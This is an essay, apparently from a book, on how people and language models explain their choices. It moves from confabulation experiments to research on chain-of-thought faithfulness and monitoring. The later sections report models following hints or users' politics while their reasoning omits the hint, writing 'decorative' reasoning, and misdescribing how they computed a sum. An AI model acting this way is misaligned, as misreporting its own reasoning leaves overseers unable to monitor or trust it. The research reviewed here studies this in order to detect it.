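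O'Brien thinks simulation succeeds where two familiar accounts of reasons fail. Some philosophers explain an action by the agent's states of mind. O'Brien argues that neither these states nor what they are about can make the action intelligible in the right way. Others explain it by a fact that counts in its favour, but they can't account for people who act on bad reasons. Suppose Mary goes to London because her horoscope recommends travel. Nothing about the horoscope counts in favour of the trip, but Marty can pretend to trust it and see why she went. O'Brien concludes that we should stop assuming that the agent's reason explains her action. She also rejects what she calls the realist picture of action explanation. On her view, Marty explains the trip by going through the deliberation himself, not by describing an explanatory connection between Mary's reason and her trip.

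If there is no connection for Marty to describe, we need to know how he could get it wrong. He clearly does if he imagines that Mary wants to see John when she can't stand him, because he starts from a desire she doesn't have. He also fails if he starts from her actual beliefs and desires and concludes that she should stay at home. The second failure may be Marty's fault, or Mary's mind may be very different from his. O'Brien counts it in favour of her view that it explains why we can't understand people with "alien" psychologies. We might be unable to reach the conclusion of Davidson's man who had a yen to drink a can of paint. But if he drank it, we could know that he did it because of the yen, which suggests that we can know someone's reason without being able to simulate their thinking.

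It is harder to say what has gone wrong if Marty reaches the right conclusion from the wrong reason. Suppose Mary wants to see both John and Joan, and knows that they are both in London, but is going only in order to see Joan. Marty starts from her wish to see John and concludes that he should go to London. Everything he has assumed about her is true, and he has reached the same conclusion as she did. If this is enough to explain her trip, then a simulation about John explains it as well as one about Joan, and Davidson's problem returns. If it isn't enough, Marty must have failed to reproduce Mary's actual deliberation. But then there was a fact about her deliberation for him to match, and it is unclear how much of the realist picture O'Brien has given up.

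O'Brien's later argument about presuppositions (2018) doesn't remove the difficulty. Even if Marty only presupposes that the considerations he used were the ones that moved Mary, he still relies on a fact about her that he did not create.

Psychologists also disagree about whether people simulate each other when they explain decisions. In *Against Simulation*, Saxe (2005) argues from the mistakes people make about each other that they do not simulate, and that children and adults instead rely on an intuitive theory of the mind, much as they rely on a naive theory of physics. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* grants that anyone who simulates will sometimes get another person wrong, and takes the challenge to be that the mistakes are systematic. In some experiments adults consistently overestimate how rational other people are, and in others they underestimate it.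 The paper argues that simulation can account for these patterns too. O'Brien's proposal does not depend on this dispute, since it concerns what an explanation has to achieve. But if ordinary people explain each other's decisions well enough using a theory, it is harder to maintain that an explanation requires simulation.

Marty could check his simulation by running it again with something changed. If he imagines hearing that John has left London, he will conclude that he should unpack. He can then tell Mary that John has left and see what she does. If she keeps packing, he has probably simulated the wrong deliberation, even though it led him to the right city.

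## The shoppers and the stockings: people who misstate why they chose

Marty tests his explanation of Mary's trip by changing one thing and watching what she does. Psychologists do something similar with groups of people. They vary one feature of a situation, see whether it affects what people choose, and ask them why they chose it. If people leave out the feature that made the difference, they may seem not to know their own reasons.

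### Four identical pairs

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the most famous experiment of this kind. Under the guise of a consumer survey, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. (The paper gives no figures for the two middle pairs.) In a companion study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also chose the right-most one far more often than chance would predict. The researchers found this position effect by accident, after trying and failing to manipulate the smell of the garments.

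When the interviewers asked people why they had chosen a particular pair, they cited qualities such as its "knit, sheerness, and weave", according to *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge*. Nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers then asked directly whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or the interviewer were mad.

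Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by relying on theories about what would plausibly lead someone to make them, not by observing what went on in their own minds. People recognise weave, but not being on the right, as a reason to like stockings. If the plausible cause is the real one, the person's answer is correct, even though she did not find it by looking inwards.

The stockings were one of several demonstrations. In another, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, which was "Tide" for the detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked to explain their answers, students said things like "My mother uses Tide" and hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could remember them.

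People also reported influences that the researchers could not detect. In one study, 152 students read a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but this made no measurable difference to how moving students found the passage. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted much the same, so those who had may also have been relying on a shared theory.

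Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from these studies how often people are wrong in general. But they were not very good at finding such situations. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect mattered.

### False, or only incomplete?

Suppose one of the shoppers says she chose the rightmost pair because it was softer. Her explanation is false, since the pairs were identical and what follows "because" must be true for the explanation to be true. But she could instead say she chose it because it *seemed* softer, and whether that is true depends on what happened while she was handling the stockings.

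Perhaps the last pair did seem softer to the shopper, and she chose it for that reason. Its position would then help to explain why it seemed softer, just as being a dutiful daughter helped to explain why Jess went to the hospital. The position would be a hidden cause that did not compete with her reason, and her explanation would be true but incomplete. Or she may have picked the last pair without noticing how soft it was, and thought of softness only when the interviewer asked, in which case the reason she gave was false. Or the pair may have seemed softer without this affecting her choice, which would make softness a candidate reason but not the operative one.

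Psychologists say that people "confabulate" when they sincerely give an explanation they have made up. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* treats the shoppers as the paradigm case. It argues that because the stockings were all the same, the shoppers would not generally have based their preference on a reason, even a merely perceived one. But identical things can seem different, especially to someone who has just been asked which is best.

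The main published criticism of the 1977 study starts from this possibility. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, credit it to a 1978 paper by Smith and Miller. They distinguish the considerations that lead to a decision at the moment of choice from the earlier causes of those considerations. Someone may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, and believe this because her mother told her so years ago. Even if she has forgotten her mother's advice, she can be right about why she ordered the spinach.

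Position may have affected the shoppers in a similarly indirect way. Wilson and Nisbett later confirmed that people had examined the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Newell and Shanks suggest that a shopper might prefer each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. Since the pairs were identical, she would choose the last one, and she could truthfully say she had judged by quality. They compare her to someone who views four apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

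If everyone had followed this rule strictly, everyone would have chosen the right-most pair, which they did not. But a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose that a shopper compares each new pair with the best so far, and that her impression of which is better is as random as the toss of a coin. Her chances of ending up with each pair are then:

- fourth pair: 1/2, because it only has to win the last comparison
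- third pair: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
- second pair: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8
- first pair: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, because it has to win all three comparisons

She is four times as likely to choose the right-most pair as the left-most, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found, although she has no preference for pairs on the right or for those she sees later. So the position effect could arise among people who judged only by how the stockings seemed to them, though this doesn't show that the shoppers chose in this way.

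Sandis, in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons* (2015), accuses psychologists of overlooking his distinction between people's reasons and whatever else motivates them. He argues that people often correctly name the considerations they acted on but have little idea why they took them to be reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a paper on the stockings in the journal *Philosophy*, similarly argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A person might be well aware of comparing the stockings without knowing what determined the result.

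These arguments show only that the shoppers' answers could be true. Newell and Shanks say that to establish an unconscious influence, researchers would have to show that people deny having compared the pairs one after another, which Nisbett and Wilson did not ask about. But the answer would not settle whether a shopper's reason was false, since she could remember comparing the pairs and still have made up the claim about softness.

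A better test would measure how soft the stockings seemed to people before they had a choice to defend. Researchers could have half of them start from the right and half from the left, and ask everyone to rate the softness of each pair before learning they would have to pick one. If people tended to rate the last pair they handled as the softest, and chose whichever pair they had rated highest, that would suggest that the order affected their choices by changing how soft the stockings seemed. "It seemed softer" would then be a true but incomplete explanation. If they kept choosing the last pair after rating an earlier one as softer, and still said they had chosen it for its softness, their explanation would be false. Rating the stockings might make people pay more attention to softness, so the researchers would also need a group that chose without rating them.

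The criticism fits some of the other studies less well. In one, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved either warmly or coldly. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found them irritating. These students said that these traits had made them like him less, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged his accent. They were ruling out an influence that the experiment had demonstrated, which goes further than leaving out a cause. But they were asked what had influenced their feelings, and someone can be badly wrong about that and still know why she picked a pair of stockings.

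Nisbett and Wilson also claimed that people explain their own responses hardly any better than observers do. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people did better than observers. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that the evidence for unconscious influences is only as good as the measures of awareness behind it, but think Newell and Shanks understate that evidence.

### The wrong photograph

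The stockings study shows that something affected the group, but it also can't identify a single person who gave a false account. If position had made no difference, about a quarter of the shoppers would still have chosen the right-most pair. So a shopper who chose that pair and denied that its position had influenced her may have been right.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual misstates the reason for a choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the 15 pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

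The researchers carried out 354 swaps, and people noticed only 46 of them (13 per cent) at the time. Including swaps that people later claimed in interviews to have noticed, the total was still no more than 26 per cent. Some people had two seconds to choose, some five, and some as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

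People who did not notice a swap usually explained why they had chosen the face in their hand. Someone who had picked a blonde woman but was holding a photograph of a dark-haired one might say he liked her dark hair. Independent raters, who did not know which photographs had been swapped, found the explanations of swapped and unswapped choices equally detailed, emotional and confident. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews had ruled out the possibility that people were just too polite to mention that something odd had happened.

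The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, and asked them to taste or smell their choice again and explain why they had chosen it. People detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

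The man who chose the blonde woman and then said dark hair was his reason can't be defended in the same way as the shopper. His explanation is false because the woman in the photograph he pointed at didn't have dark hair, and we don't need a theory about the causes of his choice to see this. But it fails in a simple way, because he wrongly believes he chose the dark-haired woman and gives a reason for that choice.

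Not all of the explanations were false in this way. Many were so general that they could have applied to either face. Some people described the face they had really chosen, for instance by saying they liked a woman's smile while holding a photograph of someone who looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call this an unquestionable case of truthful report. These people still remembered something about their choice, even though they failed to notice the swap.

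In these results, people sound just the same when they must be making up their reasons as when they explain ordinary choices. A confident and detailed explanation is therefore not much evidence that the person is right, and we need some independent way to check it. On what the researchers call a radical reading, the results cast doubt even on explanations of ordinary choices, because people may usually make up their reasons. The results don't show this, just as the existence of good forgeries doesn't show that most banknotes are forged.

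### Flats, films and weights

One way to check is to ask people how much each feature of their options mattered to them, and compare their answers with what they chose. Suppose that Nora is choosing a flat and cares only about size and quiet. Each flat has a score between 0 and 1 for both features. If she weighs them up in the simplest way, the value of a flat to her is

(weight of size × size score) + (weight of quiet × quiet score),

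and she chooses the flat with the higher value.

In Nora's first choice, one flat is ahead by 0.5 on size and the other by 0.4 on quiet. She picks the larger one, so 0.5 times her weight for size must be more than 0.4 times her weight for quiet, which means that size has at least 0.8 times the weight of quiet. In her second choice, the larger flat is ahead by only 0.4 and the quieter one by 0.6. She picks the quieter one, so size has at most 1.5 times the weight of quiet.

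If Nora now says that size mattered four times as much as quiet, she is wrong, because with those weights she would have picked the larger flat both times. If she says they mattered about equally, her account fits both choices. Real people are less consistent than this, so researchers look for the weights that best fit a long series of choices.

With more features, researchers can measure accuracy by the correlation between the weights a person reports and the weights inferred from their choices. The correlation is 1 if the two sets rise and fall exactly in step, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the weights inferred from Nora's choices are 0.8 for size, 0.6 for quiet and 0.1 for the kitchen. If she reports 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the correlation is 0.97. If she reports 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, it is −0.97.

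Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used this method with people who each made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine features. Some chose between imaginary homes to rent. Others chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one they picked. The average correlation between reported and inferred weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

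These people might have inferred their weights from their remembered choices, as an observer who saw the choices could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers according to how well they identified the weights. The people who had made the choices still did better, by 0.17 on average for homes and 0.25 for films. Observers similar in age and background to the person they were judging did no better than the rest, which counts against the explanation that the choosers did better because they knew more about their own habits. Morris and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that people have some direct awareness of how they choose, but they do not claim to have proved it.

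The results surprised specialists. When the researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of only 0.44. Earlier research had given them some reason for pessimism. For example, Newell and Shanks mention a 1972 study in which the correlation was only 0.34 for 13 stockbrokers selecting stocks. Morris and colleagues think researchers in that period misjudged how much people knew because they assumed everyone weighs all the features. Only 40 per cent of the people in Morris and colleagues' own studies did so. The others took shortcuts, such as looking at only one feature.

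People may also know more about their weights than they can put into numbers. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts of inferred weights, one based on their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest. The three included the doctor's own chart 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

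Even in the studies by Morris and colleagues, people were much worse at saying *how* they had combined the features than at saying which ones mattered. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified their method, when guessing would have given about 17 per cent. Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured explained the differences.

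This is compatible with the finding about the stockings. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, and set out the nine features in a table. They asked about the considerations people were weighing, whereas Nisbett and Wilson asked about an influence that hardly anyone would think of as a consideration. A person could report perfectly the weight she gave to size and quiet, yet never notice that she favoured whichever flat was on the right. Morris and colleagues propose using subtle visual cues to change how people choose, then testing whether they can report the change. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests that people might learn to report some hidden influences with training. For example, people tend to like familiar things more but don't usually mention familiarity as a reason. If they began to mention it after learning to attend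 to their own thoughts, they could have been aware of its influence all along.

The inferred weights also partly help with Davidson's challenge. Suppose Nora likes a good kitchen and the flat she chose has one, but over 100 choices the kitchens made no difference to her picks. This is good evidence that the kitchen was merely a candidate reason. But if size and quiet both had large weights and the flat was better on both, the weights can't show that she chose it for its size alone. They describe a pattern over many choices, like the friend's claim that a man keeps his promises only when he stands to gain.

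### Refusing the correction

The shoppers and the interviewer disagreed about why the shoppers had chosen their stockings, even after the interviewer suggested that position might have played a part. If agreement made explanations true, as von Wright held, their dispute would remain undecided. Yet Nisbett and Wilson judged the shoppers' accounts mistaken, however sincere, based on a comparison that no shopper was able to make.

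Von Wright could reply that the two sides were answering different questions. Position was nobody's reason, so a shopper who thought the interviewer was asking for her reason was right to reject the suggestion, and her worried look was somewhat understandable. If she meant that the position of the stockings had no effect on her choice, she was making a causal claim, which could be false even if she was sincere. He could also point out that the man with the wrong photograph was mistaken about what he had done, and von Wright never thought that agreement settles what a person has done.

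A case in which nearly everyone agrees is more awkward for him. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more witnesses. In one experiment, people overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. Latané and Darley say they asked participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the presence of others had influenced them. The participants kept denying it. The researchers also described the experiments to other people, who agreed that the presence of others would make no difference.

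So a man who stayed in his seat and a friend who questioned him about it could easily agree, without any pressure on either side, that the other witnesses had not influenced him. They would agree because they shared mistaken ideas about what affects people in emergencies, and they would probably have agreed whether or not the witnesses had influenced him.

Von Wright can say that the experimental results, like the sister's letter about the promise, ought to change both men's minds. But the results concern what people do on average. Some people stay in their seats even when alone, and this man may be one of them. If he is, he is right to refuse the correction, although neither he nor the experimenter can show that he is.

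## The language model that follows a hint: testing written reasoning

Researchers can ask a language model the same question twice with one thing changed. They couldn't run a similar test on one of the shoppers, because she would remember her first choice when asked to choose again with the stockings in a different order. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether that reasoning mentions the change.

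A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time calculating what is likely to come next given the text so far. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) gives the example of asking a model for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13 cm, and then that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. It can use the "13 cm" it has already written to work out the next line, so writing out the steps often leads to better answers. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. They look like a statement of reasons because they come before the answer, count in its favour and seem to lead to it.

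A stated rationale consists of the reasons that a person or system gives for an action or answer. It is faithful if it correctly represents what produced that action or answer. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is correct, so a rationale that contains bad arithmetic is faithful if the bad arithmetic led to the answer. We can ask whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful without deciding whether the model has beliefs or acts for reasons, because something produced the answer either way.

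### Forty changed answers

The most common test of faithfulness uses a hint:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again, but add a hint at another answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks it's C."
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Suppose they ask 100 questions with four options each, and the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The other 60 questions don't count, because there is no evidence that the hint affected the model's answers to them.

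But a model can also change its answer without a hint, since it usually picks the next piece of text with some randomness. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by counting switches to the two options that were neither the model's first answer nor the hinted one. Suppose there were 8 of these. If random switches are spread evenly, about 4 went to each option, so about 4 of the 40 switches to the hinted answer would have happened anyway. The hint then accounts for 36 switches, and the corrected rate is 10/36, or about 28 per cent.

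However, random switches may not be spread evenly. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model may get a hard question wrong the first time and right the second without any help. If the hint gives the right answer, many of the switches may be of this kind. If 12 of the 40 switches were, the rate would be 10/28, or 36 per cent.

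### Results from 2026 and before

Unfaithful reasoning still occurs in the latest models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what three leading developers had published up to October 2026. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its Claude models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is in some scenarios less faithful than that of a model from the previous generation. Google DeepMind's safety reports do not systematically cover faithfulness, and none of the three developers publishes results from a full set of tests.

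More detailed figures are available for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, tested 15 of them. They gave the models clues about what the user would like to hear, rather than hints at a correct answer. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model receives a clue to the user's politics. The clue is either in the user's message or comes from a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model has to infer them.

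Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, not just a mention of the user's views. The difference resembles the one between candidate and operative reasons. A model that writes "The user seems to be conservative" mentions a consideration that might bear on its answer. If it adds "so I'll argue against resettlement", it presents that consideration as the basis for its answer.

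All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the user's views, and also when the clue came from a tool. The gap for tool clues ranged from 8 percentage points in one model to 77 in another. Yet the answers followed the user's views in roughly half of the cases, however the clue arrived. If, for example, half of all answers follow the clue and the reasoning records the decision in 30 per cent of these, then 35 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.7) follow the clue without any record of a decision to do so. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model had taken no firm side without a clue, so the clue probably made a difference in most of them.

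In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave more traditional hints to 12 open-weight models. The models switched to a hinted wrong answer in 10,276 cases, and another language model, acting as judge, found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across models and was not consistently higher for larger ones. It was 36 per cent when the hint was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation, and 79 per cent when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

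These rates are much higher than those that made the problem well known. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice academic questions. Young reports that when a hint influenced an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning still mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. This line of research goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right option always came in the same place. The pattern changed models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned it, just as no shopper mentioned the position of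 the stockings.

Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 75 per cent, not 39. He suggests the difference arose because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. That definition matters a great deal. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness, as these studies measure it, is not an objective property of a model. Three methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 13 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one method and seventh under another. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether a passing mention of the hint is enough, or whether the reasoning must present the answer as depending on it.

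### What an omission shows

The hint test rests on the demanding assumption that a true explanation of an answer must name whatever made the difference to it. By that standard, "I chose them because they seemed softer" would fail as an explanation even if the last pair of stockings really had seemed softer to the shopper, because it leaves out the pair's position.

The written reasoning contains statements about the triangle but not the claim "I am answering 30 because of these calculations", so leaving out a hint need not make any of it false. Similarly, Freitag thought that when Mary told people John was in London, she asserted nothing about how this was connected with her trip. The reasoning can be unfaithful only if we treat it as an account of where the answer came from, as people usually do.

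Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model carries out a huge number of calculations at once, so any account of them in a sequence of sentences has to leave most of them out. For some of the models they studied, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful according to other tests. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when allowed to write more text. Many omissions may therefore be due to a lack of space, although this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer.

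*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking instead why a model's reasoning mentions anything at all. Training rewards a model for right answers, and writing helps it reach them mainly when it has to work out something it can't get from the question in one go, such as the third side of the triangle. A hint that the answer is C is already in the question, so the model gains nothing by copying it out.

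*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains what Turpin and colleagues tested using a simple causal picture, in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. An unmentioned hint can affect the answer in two ways. It might bypass the reasoning, so that the model would have answered C whatever it had written. Or it might work through the reasoning. Perhaps the hint makes the model look harder for points in favour of C, and it finds one and answers C because of it. Then the point it wrote down helped produce the answer, although the model would not have written it without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints can act through the reasoning.

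So leaving out an influence is different from writing reasoning that has no effect on the answer, and we can't tell from the hint test alone which has happened. An omission can still mislead, because someone who reads a sensible argument for C will probably expect the model to answer C again next time, when the hint may be gone or may point to B.

### Changing the reasoning

A second kind of test alters the reasoning but not the question. In the triangle example, we could replace "13 cm" with "14 cm" and let the model continue from there. If it now gives the perimeter as 31 cm, it was relying on that line. If it still gives 30 cm, it seems not to have relied on it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes how models could often reach the correct answer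 anyway. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a lot from task to task.

This test assumes that a true explanation cites something that helped to cause the answer. It applies Davidson's requirement for explanations of action to written reasoning, which must do more than make sense of the answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports tests of individual reasoning steps in 16 models. A step is necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if the model can recover the answer from that step alone. When general-purpose models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, solved school maths problems or judged whether a film review was positive, fewer than 18 per cent of their steps were necessary. The paper calls this reasoning "decorative". o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, did much better. On five of six tasks, 74 to 88 per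 cent of its steps were necessary and hardly any were sufficient, but on medical questions only 24 per cent were necessary.

A model's written reasoning may have no effect on its answer simply because the task is easy. A capable model can tell at once that a review calling a film "very, very slow" is negative, and the reasoning it writes won't change that answer. Lanham and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much a model's answer depended on its reasoning, and found that a medium-sized model scored as more faithful than both smaller and larger ones. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* argues that such a measure partly reflects how good a model is at the task.

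Backup reasons, like the yoghurt that would have taken the shopper to the supermarket even without cheap avocados, are also a problem for the test. If a model writes down two good arguments for an answer, we may be able to remove either without changing the answer, even if the model was using the one we removed. A step can also be necessary even though the reasoning leaves out something important. If a hint leads the model to a bad argument for C, and that argument leads it to answer C, the reasoning passes the second test but fails the first.

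*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) combines the two tests by comparing a model's reasoning on 100 questions with and without a cue that suggests an answer. The model switched to the suggested answer on 58 questions, had already given it without the cue on 37, and resisted the cue on 5. With the cue, far fewer steps of the reasoning affected the answer, even on the 37 questions where the answer stayed the same. The cue therefore seems to have determined answers that had previously depended on the reasoning. On the 5 questions where the model resisted, about as many steps mattered as without the cue, though 5 cases are too few to prove much. So hints do sometimes stop the reasoning from affecting the answer, which is a more serious failure than the reasoning not mentioning the hint.

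Both kinds of test compare a model's outputs with one another without examining what happens inside it, a limitation that *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* credits Parcalabescu and Frank with pointing out. A psychologist who moves the stockings around faces the same limitation. Such comparisons can show that something made a difference, but they give only indirect evidence of how it did so.

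### Does the text explain the answer?

Barez and colleagues deny that a chain of thought is enough to explain a model's answer. They call it faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose everything that was causally relevant, though not every detail of the calculation. The hint test mostly checks disclosure, while altering the reasoning mostly checks whether the answer depends on the steps.

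The first condition, soundness, seems out of place if the question is whether an explanation is true. Othello killed Desdemona because he believed something false, and an explanation that reports his bad reasoning is better than one that corrects it. Barez and colleagues include soundness because they are asking when people can rely on the text, for example in medicine. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way of interpreting models, and they think this trust is premature.

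Some of their evidence does not involve hints. In one case, a model calculates the third side of a triangle as 16 cm when it should be 13. A few lines later it adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the perimeter right, without correcting the mistake. Following the written steps would have led to a different answer, so the model must have got the 13 in some way it did not write down. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a plausible argument each time. The arguments can't both be right, and something other than the lengths of the rivers is probably producing the answer.

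METR accepts that we can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but suggests treating the text as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, the important steps should appear on it. The hints in Anthropic's study were so simple that the models could use them without writing anything about them.

METR therefore gave models maths problems that they could not solve, together with clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email about a riddle in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and 8 inches are left. The email said that the answer to the maths problem was the riddle's solution plus 4, which made it 15. A model that got the problem right must have used the clue. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. Only three were plausible cases of a model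 neither showing the steps by which it worked out the clue nor mentioning that it was using one.

This depends on a looser definition of faithfulness than Anthropic's. In an example that METR made up, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and later writes that it wonders what 16 plus 7 is. The story about the dream is false, but the arithmetic shows how the model got 23, so METR counts the reasoning as faithful in the looser sense. In the strict sense, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, reasoning was often unfaithful even when the clues were complex.

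METR also had another language model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. It was right in 99 per cent of the runs with a clue and 96 per cent of those without. It did about as well at detecting clues so simple that the first model had no need to write about them. This test requires only that a reader can work out from the text what produced the answer, even if the text doesn't state it. That is enough for many practical purposes, but it is a weak notion of explanation, since we can often tell from a man's blush that he is embarrassed, although the blush is not a statement of his reasons.

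METR's result also has limits. The models often ignored the clues, so METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have led the models to mention the clues unusually often. It tested only three models, all from 2025.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, ran a similar comparison on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some of their hints simply gave an answer. Others required a calculation, such as numbering the letters from A = 0, adding X and D, and taking the remainder after dividing by 4. Here 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hinted answer is C. With the simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer and left the hint unmentioned more often than it would have chosen that answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points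 and was largest for GPT-5.5. With the hints that required a calculation, the difference was never more than 5 points, and models that followed such a hint generally wrote out the calculation.

Dhoot and Hao admit that the models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't work them out, not because writing makes a model more candid. But in a further experiment, models usually wrote about a hint even when they could work it out without writing anything. The share of unmentioned hints never rose above 30 per cent for any combination of model and task.

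Which tasks require written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models could multiply large numbers only by writing out the steps, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do it without writing them out. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reports a large increase in GPT-6 Astra's ability to do tasks without written reasoning. METR's strongest result applies only to tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning, and there are now fewer of these.

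## The language model that adds 36 and 59: when the stated method is not the one used

A language model can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is how children learn to add at school. But when the researchers traced the calculations that had produced the 95, they found that the model had used a different method.

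### Two routes to 95

One part of the model estimated the size of the sum. Internal signals for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a signal that the sum was near 92. Another part worked out the last digit, having in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer. In the school method, carrying the one makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8. The model used the estimate for this instead of carrying, and neither part needed the other's result.

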